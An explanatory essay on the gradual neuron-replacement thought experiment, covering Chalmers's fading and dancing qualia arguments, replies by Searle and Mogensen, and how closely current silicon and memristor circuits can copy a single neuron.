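# Neuron-silicon hybrids and the gradual replacement thought experiment

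## The thought experiment and the conditions a real case must meet

Gradual replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon swaps the neurons of a living brain for electronic parts, a few at a time, while the brain keeps working. Each part does the job of the neuron it replaces. The surgeon continues until no neurons remain, and the question is what happens to the person's experience during the process. Philosophers have argued about this since about 1980, mostly as a way to ask whether consciousness depends on the brain's material or only on how its parts work together.

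Neuroscientists have built systems for other purposes that somewhat resemble the early steps of the thought experiment. In a hybrid circuit, living and artificial neurons influence each other in real time. A neural prosthesis is a device that connects to the nervous system and supplements or substitutes for a lost function. Whether any of these systems counts as a step in the philosophers' sense depends on what the thought experiment requires, which depends on what a neuron does.

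### What a neuron does, and what it would take to do it instead

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. The human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts lower than outside. Incoming signals open small pores in the membrane, called ion channels, and the charged atoms that flow through push the voltage up (excitation) or hold it down (inhibition). These effects last for milliseconds and add together. If the voltage passes a threshold, more channels open in a chain reaction and produce a spike, a sharp rise and fall in voltage that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the next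 cell. At some synapses, current passes directly from cell to cell.

This basic textbook description leaves things out. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Some neurons release substances that spread and change the behaviour of many cells. Glia, the non-neuronal cells between the neurons, clear away neurotransmitter and may do much more.

A neuron's local function is what it does to its neighbours, given what it receives from them. *After Life*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), describes an example in the retina, where about a million ganglion cells send their axons down the optic nerve. Each cell signals a particular result, such as a spot, a line or a movement, for one patch of the eye's photocells. To take over this function for one cell, a device would have to register the same signals from the same neighbouring cells and send the same spikes, with the same timing, down the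 same fibre. It would not need to reproduce the cell's DNA or sugar metabolism, as long as these did not affect what the neighbours receive.

### The story, step by step

Most later writers work from the version in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The surgeon begins by replacing one neuron with a silicon chip that performs the same local function. Since the chip computes digitally and the surrounding cells do not, it needs tiny transducers to convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors to convert its output back into electrical and chemical signals.

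Next the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. An ordinary digital connection can then link the two chips, without the awkward conversion between them. The replaced region grows in this way, with biochemistry remaining only along its edge. Throughout, the brain stays connected to a body that sees, hears and moves. In the last case, chips have replaced every neuron. Chalmers adds that if glia turn out to matter to the processing, the surgeon replaces them too.

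Why should swapping cells one at a time leave the whole system working as before? Chalmers's definition of functional organisation supplies the reason. To specify an organisation one lists the components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of the others and on input from outside. In symbols, component *i* follows some rule

s_i(next) = f_i(s_1, s_2, …, s_n, x)

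where the *s* terms are the present states and *x* is the outside input; similar rules give the system's outputs. The definition is silent on what the components consist of. A chip that obeys f_i leaves that rule as it was and touches none of the others, so the complete list of rules is the same after the operation as before. Repeat the step and the list is still the same. (Real neurons are noisy, so for a brain the rules would have to fix probabilities.) Two systems that share their organisation at a fine enough grain, and are in corresponding states, are what Chalmers calls functional isomorphs. The clause about states matters, because a sleeping twin might share someone's organisation without sharing their experiences.

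Chalmers considers a level of description "fine enough" if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of individual neurons probably suffices, though a coarser one might too. Describing a brain as two hemispheres that affect each other would be too coarse, because a pair of light switches might satisfy that description.

### Where the story came from

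The thought experiment grew out of a dispute over the Chinese Room. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that a program could copy every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, but this did not persuade Searle. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary on Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) described what he thought followed from Searle's view. If a speaker's brain cells were replaced with equivalent chips, the person would go on talking exactly as before, yet "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it" (reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). Steven Savitt discussed the brain simulator reply in the same journal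 in 1982 (Chalmers's footnote gives 1980, but his reference list gives 1982). Tom Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, used the idea in a sustained argument against Searle, with a patient named Fred who loses his neurons one operation at a time. Moravec reached a wider public with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His robot surgeon works through the brain in thin layers, checks a computer simulation of each layer against the living tissue, and removes the tissue once the two agree. Moravec was more interested in moving a mind into a machine than in refuting anyone. Searle presented his own version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in 1992, describing several possible outcomes, some of them grim. Chalmers's 1995 paper made the thought experiment into an argument by contradiction.

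These versions differ in their engineering. Chalmers's chips sit where the cells sat, while Moravec's simulation runs on a computer beside the operating table. In the encyclopedia's own variant, a patient called Otto gets artificial neurons that Searle, in his room, controls by radio with valves and switches. Every version preserves the local function, so the hardware can be anywhere as long as the right signals reach the right cells on time.

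### The positions at stake

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the standard example of pain. Injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the wish for it to stop, and behavior such as wincing or reaching for a painkiller. On this view, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain, whatever its underlying mechanism.

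Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in different materials if the organisation is right. Hilary Putnam made a related point in 1967: mammals, birds and octopuses all seem capable of pain although their nervous systems differ widely, and an android might be too. Functionalism is one reason to believe in substrate independence, and Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is another. The principle holds that functional isomorphs have the same experiences as a matter of natural law, which leaves open whether experience is itself a kind of organisation.

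Biological naturalism, originally Searle's name for his own position, here covers a family of views on which consciousness depends on biological properties that today's computers lack, though the views differ on which properties those are. Searle more than once rejected the claim that only neurons can be conscious. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that an artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that running a program does not supply them. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, even allowed that, for all anyone knows, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. A biological naturalist of Searle's kind therefore holds that matching the brain's pattern of signals does not guarantee experience, since experience may depend on something other than the pattern, but need not hold that every artificial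 part reduces experience.

### Coupling, bridging and substitution

The usual definition of a neural prosthesis, a device that "supplements or substitutes" for some function, covers three roles that a philosopher needs to distinguish. The review *Neuromorphic-Based Neuroprostheses for Brain Rewiring* (Chiappalone, Cota and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of each.

Coupling means that a device exchanges signals with living tissue. In dynamic clamp, for example, electronics read a neuron's voltage, calculate the current that an extra set of ion channels would pass at that voltage, and inject it. The neuron then behaves as if it had the extra channels, while keeping all of its own machinery.

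In bridging, a device carries signals across a gap. In the review's main case, experimenters used a laser to cut the connections between two groups of rat neurons in a dish. When one group fired in a burst, a chip stimulated the other, which partly restored the synchrony between them. The chip replaced the missing connections, while the living cells on both sides still did their own processing.

Substitution means that a device does the job of cells that are gone or silenced. In further experiments, the same researchers ran an artificial network of neurons on the chip to try to replace the activity of one whole population. Synchrony again only partly returned, so a device can take on the role of a group of cells without matching them.

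The roles overlap in practice. Any device that substitutes for neurons must also couple to the ones that remain, and here the same hardware served as a bridge in some experiments and as a substitute in others. The role therefore depends on how a device is used. Identifying it requires knowing what happened to the cells, which can't be determined from the circuit diagram or the word "prosthesis".

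### What a real case would need

For a real device to be a case of gradual replacement, and not just a reminder of it, four things have to be true.

1. The device substitutes for cells. Some neurons are gone, or can no longer affect the rest of the circuit, and the device does what they did.
2. It has equivalent local function. Given the same incoming signals, it has the same effects on neighbouring cells as the original cells would have had, at a grain fine enough to preserve what the whole system is disposed to do.
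3. The cells it replaces belong to tissue on which experience depends, as opposed to tissue that only supplies that tissue with input or carries out its commands.
4. The steps accumulate. Each replacement comes on top of the earlier ones, in one brain that keeps working, until artificial parts make up a large share of the tissue in question.

Substitution is the easiest condition to check. A device can replace cells without killing them. Moravec gives his patient a button that, while pressed, overrides a layer of tissue with the output of a simulation of that layer. The cells still receive signals and react to them, but nothing downstream depends on them, so the simulation has replaced them until the button is released. A device that only adds signals to an intact circuit fails this condition, however lifelike it is.

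Equivalent local function is harder, and it comes in degrees. A device might match a cell on the inputs an experimenter tried but go wrong on others, or match it for an hour and then diverge because the real synapses would have changed by then. Local function also includes chemical effects whenever a neighbouring cell responds to them. Eray Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, points out that a prosthesis that reproduced all the brain's electrical signalling might still miss part of experience, if biochemical events are part of experience. If the missing chemistry alters what other cells do, the device has failed to copy the local function. If it doesn't, the local function is intact, and philosophers disagree about whether experience is diminished.

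Good performance by the patient is also weaker evidence of equivalence than it looks, because a brain can learn to use a crude signal. A poor result from an inadequate device proves little against Chalmers's principle. He says that if silicon cannot duplicate what a neuron does, silicon systems have no bearing on the principle. Someone whose sight dims after a clumsy replacement has lost function along with experience, as every party to the dispute would have predicted.

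Applying the condition about tissue requires deciding what "depends" means. Sight depends on the eyes in that damage to them causes blindness. Yet people who lose their eyes in adult life can still dream in pictures, so the activity that visual experience rests on is presumably further in. An electronic part could therefore perfectly copy the peripheral cells it replaces and still leave that activity wholly biological. How much further in the activity lies is unsettled, so whether many devices meet this condition will be uncertain. The number of neurons in a region does not show whether consciousness depends on it. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet the rare people born without one are conscious.

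The argument depends on replacements accumulating. Almost nobody thinks that losing or replacing one neuron would make a noticeable difference to experience, and Chalmers presumes that the very early cases feel much like the original. A single successful replacement is therefore compatible with every position. People disagree about what happens to experience by the end of the series and along the way, so a real case must involve many replacements in the same brain, not one small device in each of many patients. The replacements need not cover the whole brain. Chalmers suggests that colour experience may rest largely on a small area of the visual cortex, and if so, replacing that area step by step would be enough to test the case of colour. Repeating the first operation many times is not enough, because neighbouring devices must also exchange signals with each other as the replaced region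 grows.

All four conditions describe what somebody did to a nervous system. They leave out what the subject says because a report is a measurement taken afterwards, like a reading from an electrode. Requiring the subject to report no change would be a mistake for two reasons. First, it would exclude any brain that lacks the means to answer, yet a rat whose cortex met the four conditions would be a genuine case of gradual replacement. Second, where the replacement is exact, the conditions already determine the report. Speech comes from muscles, muscles move on signals from neurons, and under perfect local equivalence those signals are what they would have been without the operation. The subject will therefore say that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. Chalmers would welcome that answer but admits that there is no point in running the experiment to hear it. In a real and imperfect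 case, the subject could report either way. A complaint of fading colours would then be a reason to examine the device, since a perfect copy could not have caused the complaint.

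## What the thought experiment is supposed to prove

Chalmers wanted to break a stalemate over whether silicon chips could have experiences. One side found it absurd that they could, merely because someone had arranged them to work like a brain. To make the point, Searle imagined such a system built from water pipes, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined one made up of the population of China. The other side answered that a mass of neurons doesn't look like a promising source of experience either, yet it is one. Both sides relied on intuition, which Chalmers considers a poor guide to a subject this puzzling.

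The dispute concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A system with absent qualia would share a conscious person's functional organisation but feel nothing. A system with inverted qualia would feel something different, perhaps seeing blue where the person sees red, while sorting and naming colours exactly as the person does. Chalmers argues that neither can happen under the actual laws of nature. He grants that both are logically possible, since they can be described without contradiction, as can a world without relativity. He describes his case as a plausibility argument, not a proof. An opponent can still believe in absent or inverted qualia, but must accept some strange consequences.

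### Fading qualia

The argument against absent qualia runs as follows.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience.
2. A series of intermediate systems then connects the two. Each system has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them share the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, vivid experience gives way to none. Either it vanishes at a single step or it fades over many.
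4. If it vanishes at a single step, replacing one neuron wipes out a whole field of experience, which would take a jump in the laws of nature unlike any known.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything it experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon isomorph probably has experience after all.

Chalmers spends little time on the possibility that experience disappears suddenly. Any particular point for the disappearance, such as when the brain is 50 or 25 per cent neural, would be arbitrary. A surgeon could make the person's experience blink on and off by swapping the critical neuron and its chip back and forth. The surgeon could even replace parts within the neuron, until a few molecules determined whether the person had any experience.

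Nature does contain abrupt changes with gradual causes, though. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, an unpublished draft, describes a vase that hangs from a rope while someone cuts the rope fibre by fibre. At some cut the rope fails and the vase smashes. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a mathematical version by Sebastián and Martínez, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

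dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L goes up and down with the number of active neurons. While L is above −1/4, the equation has a stable state in which H is at least about 0.7. Below −1/4 that state no longer exists and H falls to zero, so a tiny loss of neurons can extinguish a vivid experience.

Mogensen replies that H still passes through every value on its way down, so this is still a fade, and that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. The brain also differs from the rope. Cutting a fibre changes what the rope can do, whereas replacing a neuron with an exact functional copy changes nothing about what the brain does. The tipping point would have to lie in the law that connects matter with experience, and there is no independent evidence of one there.

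The remaining possibility is that qualia fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a person at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. He calls the half-replaced version of this person Joe. If qualia fade, Joe might see tepid pink where the original saw bright red, hear a distant rumble and feel only a mild twinge. Many shades that the original could tell apart would look the same to him. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original, so he still praises the vivid colours and complains about the noise and his head. If judging is a matter of functional organisation, he also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid, although he is wrong about all of it and has no way of finding out.

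Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep. But a drowsy person also functions differently and doesn't insist on being wide awake. A dog's colour experience is poorer than a human's, and the dog also distinguishes fewer colours. Joe would be the first known case in which experience faded while everything else stayed the same. (Chalmers sets aside people who deny their own blindness, on the grounds that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Block, as Mogensen reports, thinks it begs the question to call Joe unimpaired.)

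Chalmers's argument resembles the sorites paradox but doesn't rely on the same kind of premise. The paradox assumes that taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, which falsely implies that a single grain is a heap. The equivalent premise about consciousness would be that replacing one neuron can never make a conscious system unconscious. Chalmers allows that experience might fade by degrees, and that a last small step might take someone from the faintest experience to none. He objects to what the intermediate cases, such as Joe, would be like, and he would have the same objection to Joe if someone had built him from scratch.

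If the argument works for silicon, it works for other materials too. Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one, each doing one neuron's job. They then take over one another's jobs, recording each neuron's state on paper, until one person does all the work, a setup close to Searle's Chinese Room. Chalmers concludes that the whole system would have experiences, although the person doing the paperwork would not share them. A reader who can't believe this has a reason to look for a faulty premise.

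### Searle's three outcomes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle tells the story from the patient's point of view. The patient is going blind, so doctors plug silicon chips into the visual cortex and restore normal sight. The brain keeps deteriorating, and the doctors keep adding chips until the patient can hear them rattle.

One possible outcome is that the patient's thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before. Another is that his experience shrinks while his behaviour continues as normal. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but he hears his own voice, outside his control, report a red object. Eventually he has no experience left, and everyone thinks he is fine. In the last outcome, his mental life stays intact but he loses control of his body. He lies paralysed and listens to the doctors decide that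 he is brain dead.

Searle presents these as conceivable outcomes and doesn't predict any of them. He thinks it "empirically absurd" that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. He uses the outcomes to argue that mind and behaviour are conceptually separate, so that either could exist without the other. Chalmers doesn't dispute this as a point of logic, but he and Searle disagree about whether experience could actually shrink in the way Searle describes.

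Chalmers dismisses the paralysis case quickly, because a patient whose behaviour fails is not a functional isomorph of the original. His reply to the shrinking case is that nothing in an isomorph could account for the patient's new beliefs. Amazement, panic and the wish to cry out are mental states the original person never had. Unless mental states can change independently of the brain, something in the patient's head must correspond to them. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the surgery, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips produce the panic. A change from enjoying a basketball game to thinking "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" should make some difference to the processing.

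Searle leaves himself a possible way out, since he says that in this case the chips duplicate only "certain input-output functions of the brain". If they match the signals coming in from the senses and going out to the muscles but not the activity in between, the patient might be trapped and horrified, but would not be an isomorph either. If the chips match every neuron they replace, there is nowhere for the horror to occur. Searle could still say that experience shrinks while the patient's beliefs about it stay the same, but then the patient would be in the same position as Joe.

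### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that the isomorph experiences something. The isomorph might still see blue where the original sees red. Intermediate systems that saw purplish colours would be no stranger than the isomorph itself because, unlike Joe, they could still have intense experiences and distinguish as many shades as they claimed to. Chalmers therefore needs a different argument against inverted qualia.

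Chalmers takes the points along the series at which 10, 20, 30 per cent and so on of the brain is silicon, so going from the person to the isomorph takes ten jumps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable jumps to connect them, so at least one jump must produce a change large enough for a single person to notice. Chalmers calls the systems on either side of that jump himself and "Bill". They differ only in one circuit, at most a tenth of the brain, which is neural in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

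Surgeons then install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits constantly receive the same inputs, so their states stay matched, and a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. Until someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit plays no part in Chalmers's thinking. After the flip, he is physically the same as Bill, apart from some disconnected neural tissue. If Bill sees the apple as blue, then Chalmers, who had been seeing it as red, now sees it as blue too. Flipping the switch repeatedly makes the colour he sees alternate between red and blue.

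Yet he notices nothing, because his functional organisation develops exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He can't be surprised or even briefly distracted by the change. Chalmers finds it incredible that someone could stare at an apple with full attention while his experience of it changed from red to blue and back, and be unable to tell. He adds that the molecular details of everyone's brain change constantly. If such details could alter experience without altering function, everyone's qualia might be dancing right now. People dismiss that idea because they assume they can notice a significant change in their experience, but anyone who accepts inverted qualia has to give up that assumption.

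The limit of a tenth is a compromise. If the switch replaced half the brain, a critic could say that flipping it created a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a difference from what someone else had seen. Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 per cent might be safe. Small swaps avoid this objection but don't rule out mild inversions, because a dark red could become a slightly darker red through nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from the next. This difficulty largely disappears if colour experience depends mainly on one small area of visual cortex, since a single small swap could then produce the whole inversion. Chalmers also admits that the argument doesn't cover qualia at the unattended edge of vision, or differences that depend on a system's speed or its distant past, but he sees no good reason to think that experience varies with any of these.

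Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a more serious challenge in *Let's Dance!*. They argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the patient CarboBob when the neural circuit is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. Flipping the switch changes which of these systems gives the reports. CarboBob's experience differs from SiliBob's, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences the difference. Chalmers can answer that the patient keeps nine-tenths of his brain and is surely still the same person. But as van Heuveln and colleagues point out, noticing a change plausibly requires some recollection of what came before, and the patient's memory plays the same causal role after the flip as before it, so it will indicate a match whatever he now sees. Chalmers could accept all this and reply that he finds exactly this split between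 experience and cognition unbelievable. Someone who already doubts that memory can compare qualia in this way has less reason to find it unbelievable.

Aides raises a more practical problem. If neurons are noisy, two circuits with the same design may drift into different states, and switching between them would be like splicing together alternate frames of two slightly different films. The patient might well notice, but switching between two neural circuits would cause the same problem, so we would learn nothing about silicon from his noticing.

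The dancing argument also works against absent qualia. In this version, the switch takes the patient from vivid experience to tepid experience and back. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made a stronger case than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen, Chalmers has since changed his mind.

### Vague boundaries and whole brains

Mogensen tries to avoid both fading and sudden disappearance. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Replacing neurons with exact copies preserves the pattern, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, bit by bit. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze statue stands on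 the pedestal, but the pedestal never holds a bronze statue of anyone else.

Let E be the original vivid experience of the basketball game. The subject definitely has E early in the series and definitely has no experience late in it. In between, where Joe is, it is indeterminate whether the subject has E or no experience at all, but the subject definitely has no other experience, such as seeing tepid pink. Since Joe never definitely has a dull experience that he mistakes for a vivid one, he is not the deluded subject that Chalmers finds implausible.

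Mogensen uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism to address whether E then disappears suddenly. On this theory, a vague word such as "brain" has many acceptable precise definitions. One might require 40 per cent neural tissue and another 60. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. The definitions put the end of E at different replacements, so it is not true of any particular replacement that it ended E. As the series goes on, E counts as present on fewer and fewer of the definitions. In this sense it becomes less true that the subject has E, although E itself never gets dimmer.

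Some philosophers think instead that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. In that case a single replacement ends the experience, but Mogensen thinks this is less mysterious than it sounds. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. Similarly, the content of Joe's experience might stay intact while its physical basis degrades.

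This reply has a gap if the surgeon replaces the visual neurons first. One would expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his other experiences, so he would be definitely conscious and definitely wrong about seeing. To rule this out, Mogensen needs to assume what he calls neural holism, the view that the parts of a conscious pattern of brain activity are conscious only because they belong to the whole. As long as the whole still counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, including the vision that his chips now handle. If the status of the whole is unclear, so is the status of every part. People who go blind from damage to the visual cortex are different because their whole pattern of brain activity no longer contains visual information. In the earlier working paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen calls the need for holism the greatest weakness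 of his response.

Chalmers cannot easily attack that weakness, because he accepts a similar holism about experience, with some caveats. Some who reject holism think that activity confined to the back of the brain can be conscious by itself. But a person might not be able to report such activity, so their view also casts doubt on Chalmers's claim that rational people judge their own experiences correctly.

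The idea of borderline consciousness is harder to accept. Searle and Chalmers both think that a system either has experience or doesn't. Mogensen replies that animals evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Mogensen also argues that anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect it to have borderline cases, because "brain" is a vague term. Still, whether someone has a throbbing headache seems like a different kind of question from exactly when a statue stops being bronze, which matters little. It is odd for the presence of a headache to depend on how much silicon something can contain and still be called a "brain".

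Mogensen directs his objection at the fading argument, but it also seems to work against the version of the dancing argument aimed at people who think the silicon isomorph feels nothing. For that version to work, a flip of the switch must take the patient from vivid to tepid experience. On Mogensen's account, nobody in the series definitely has a tepid experience, so a flip could at most take the patient from a definite experience to a borderline case or, if the borderline region is narrow, to no experience at all. If there were no experience, nobody would be present to miss anything, as Mogensen says of the possible gaps between moments of ordinary consciousness. After the next flip the patient would wrongly remember an unbroken view of the game, but that mistake is much less bizarre than watching an apple turn blue without noticing.

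The objection is less helpful to someone who thinks the isomorph sees blue, because the later systems then definitely have a different experience from the original, which Mogensen's account excludes. It may not help to treat the middle of the series as a borderline region between red and blue, where no single flip takes anyone from definitely seeing red to definitely seeing blue. Surgeons could install several switches and flip them in quick succession. The patient would be conscious throughout and would end up seeing blue without noticing the change, though replacing so much at once might bring back the worry about a new person. Mogensen's reply therefore better supports biological naturalists who say that silicon isomorphs feel nothing than those who say that isomorphs feel something different.

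### Isomorphs only

All of these arguments, like the principle they support, concern only functional isomorphs. Mogensen points out that this makes the principle weaker than many people expect a claim of substrate independence to be. The laws of nature might allow only neurons, glia and the like to have the required organisation, in which case the principle would be true but would not apply to any silicon system.

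A faulty chip therefore can't refute the principle. It also can't be used in the dancing argument, because switching between two circuits that behave differently gives the patient something to notice. To threaten the principle, an opponent would need a device that copies the function exactly and still changes the experience. Chalmers doesn't think the argument depends on silicon. If chips were too bulky to fit where neurons go, he expects that gradual replacement would still be possible between some other pair of systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those systems. But it doesn't follow that any particular device qualifies, since that depends on how closely the device copies the cells it replaces.

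## How closely a device can copy one neuron

Electronic circuits can now reproduce much of how the voltage inside a single neuron changes. They match the timing of its spikes less well, and most leave out its chemistry. The engineers who built them mainly wanted better implants or more efficient computers, so they seldom measured whether neighbouring cells would respond to the device as they did to the original neuron, which is what local function depends on.

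### Modelling the voltage

The simplest electronic neuron consists of a capacitor, which stores charge, next to a resistor, through which the charge leaks away. Engineers call this the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The voltage V follows

C dV/dt = −(V − V_rest)/R + I

where C is the capacitance, R the resistance of the leak, V_rest the resting voltage and I the incoming current. When V reaches a threshold, the circuit sends out a spike and V drops back. Inputs that arrive close together add up, and inputs that arrive far apart leak away before they can. This captures the basic arithmetic of a neuron, but the spike has no shape of its own because the designer puts it in by hand.

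A single component, the memristor, can do all this. Its resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. In some types, a thin metal filament forms when the voltage gets high enough and dissolves when the voltage falls, which provides both the threshold and the leak. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) describes a neuron made from one memristor that recovers within a millisecond of firing, about as fast as a living cell, and uses 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) each time it fires.

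The more detailed approach goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out in 1952 how ion channels produce a spike. In their model, each type of channel carries its own current:

C dV/dt = I_s − Σ I_i, with I_i = g_i m^p h^q (V − E_i)

Here I_s is the current that the experimenter injects, g_i is the channel type's maximum conductance, and E_i is the voltage at which its ions stop flowing in either direction. The variables m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Sodium channels have p = 3 and q = 1, and the main potassium channels have p = 4 and q = 0. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage, at its own speed:

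dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m)/τ(V)

In this model, the spike follows from how the channels behave and doesn't have to be drawn in by hand. A rise in voltage opens the sodium gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. Then the slower h gate shuts the sodium channels while potassium flows out, and the voltage comes back down.

Khoyratee, Grassia and colleagues (2019), in *Optimized Real-Time Biomimetic Neural Network on FPGA for Bio-hybridization*, programmed equations of this kind into a reconfigurable digital chip. The chip ran 500 neurons and 25,000 synapses in real time, using 3 per cent of its resources. The synapses imitate four kinds of receptor, although the "neurotransmitter" is only a number in an equation. The team compared the chip with the original equations and presented it as a first step towards connecting such networks to living cells. Running in real time matters because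 a neuron that responds to its neighbours too slowly has the wrong local function, however accurate its responses are. By the team's account, the JUQUEEN supercomputer took five minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, which is 300 times too slow.

### A silicon neuron fitted to living cells

Among these devices, the circuit in *Optimal solid state neurons* (Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) most closely matches a living neuron. The currents through its transistors follow equations very similar to Hodgkin and Huxley's. Because the circuit is analogue, it doesn't calculate these equations step by step. Each group of transistors represents one type of ion channel.

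The team recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, some from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and some from a part of the brain stem that controls breathing. They injected each cell with 60 currents, each lasting 10 seconds and mixing sudden steps with irregular waves. A computer then searched for the settings at which the circuit's equations best reproduced about one second of the recorded voltage. With those settings fixed, the team predicted how the cell would respond to the rest of that current and to other currents not used in the fit. The predicted voltage matched the recorded voltage by 94 to 97 per cent.

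The score of at least 94 per cent is 100 per cent minus the typical (root-mean-square) error in the voltage, as a share of the full voltage range. It is not the percentage of spikes the circuit got right. Because spikes are so brief, a prediction could be wrong by the full range for 7 milliseconds out of two seconds, be perfect the rest of the time, and still score 94. Abu-Hassan and colleagues also measured how well the predicted spikes coincided with the real ones. In the examples they give, the figures were 29 and 43 per cent for the hippocampal cell and 71 and 56 per cent for the breathing cell.

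For local function, the second set of figures matters more, since spikes are what trigger most of the neurotransmitter that the next cell receives. (The voltage between spikes isn't irrelevant. Khoyratee and colleagues cite evidence that it also affects how much transmitter a cell releases.)

Some of the mismatch may come from the cells. Random fluctuations shift a neuron's spikes, so the same cell doesn't respond identically to the same steady current twice. A fair target would therefore be to match the cell as well as it matches itself on a second run. When the team fitted their equations to a computer-generated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which has no such noise, spike coincidence rose to 91 and 97 per cent. The method works when the target follows similar equations, but these results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from noise and how much from biology that the circuit lacks.

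The result has other limits. The predictions for living cells came from solving the circuit's equations on a computer. In a separate test on a simpler neuron with three types of channel, the equations agreed very well with a physical chip. The team also used drugs to block signals from other cells in the slice, and injected current straight into the cell body. In a working brain, most signals arrive on the dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body, and the model has no active dendrites. The team suggests adding a second compartment for them. The experiment also did not connect the circuit to a living cell. It tested whether the circuit responds like a neuron, but not the other half of local function, which is whether the circuit can affect its neighbours as a neuron does.

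### Voltage, energy and chemistry

The circuit works between 0 and 1.8 volts, while the neuron's voltage ranges from about −100 to +45 millivolts, so the team had to scale up the recorded voltages about twelvefold to fit. Chalmers's imaginary chip has converters for this, but a device that worked at the cell's voltage would need less conversion.

Memristors typically need more than 0.5 volts, whereas biological signals stay below 0.1, according to *Memristors with Biomaterials for Biorealistic Neuromorphic Applications* (2022). *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (2020) describes using tiny protein wires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* to lower this voltage. The wires help silver ions turn into metal, so the device's conductive filament forms at a much lower voltage. In *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces* (2021), 117 such devices switched at 65 millivolts on average,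 with a standard deviation of 14, and needed currents similar to those across a neuron's membrane. An artificial neuron built this way also adds up inputs over time somewhat as a living one does. The devices thus match a neuron's voltage, current and some aspects of its timing, but the 2020 paper mentions direct communication with tissue only as something they might make easier.

A neighbouring cell can't detect how much energy a device uses, except perhaps as heat. The solid-state neuron used 579 picojoules per spike, nearly 60,000 times as much as the single-memristor neuron, yet it is by far the better copy of a particular cell. Energy use matters more when many neurons are replaced. Abu-Hassan and colleagues measured the circuit at 240 spikes per second, a rate at which it consumed 139 nanowatts. Replacing all 86 billion neurons in a brain with these circuits would therefore consume about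 12 kilowatts inside the skull. This figure is pessimistic, because most neurons fire far less often and the team hadn't optimised the circuit for low power. Size is also a problem. Santora (2020), in *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, describes the chip as a quarter of the size of a postage stamp, while a neuron's cell body is at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across.

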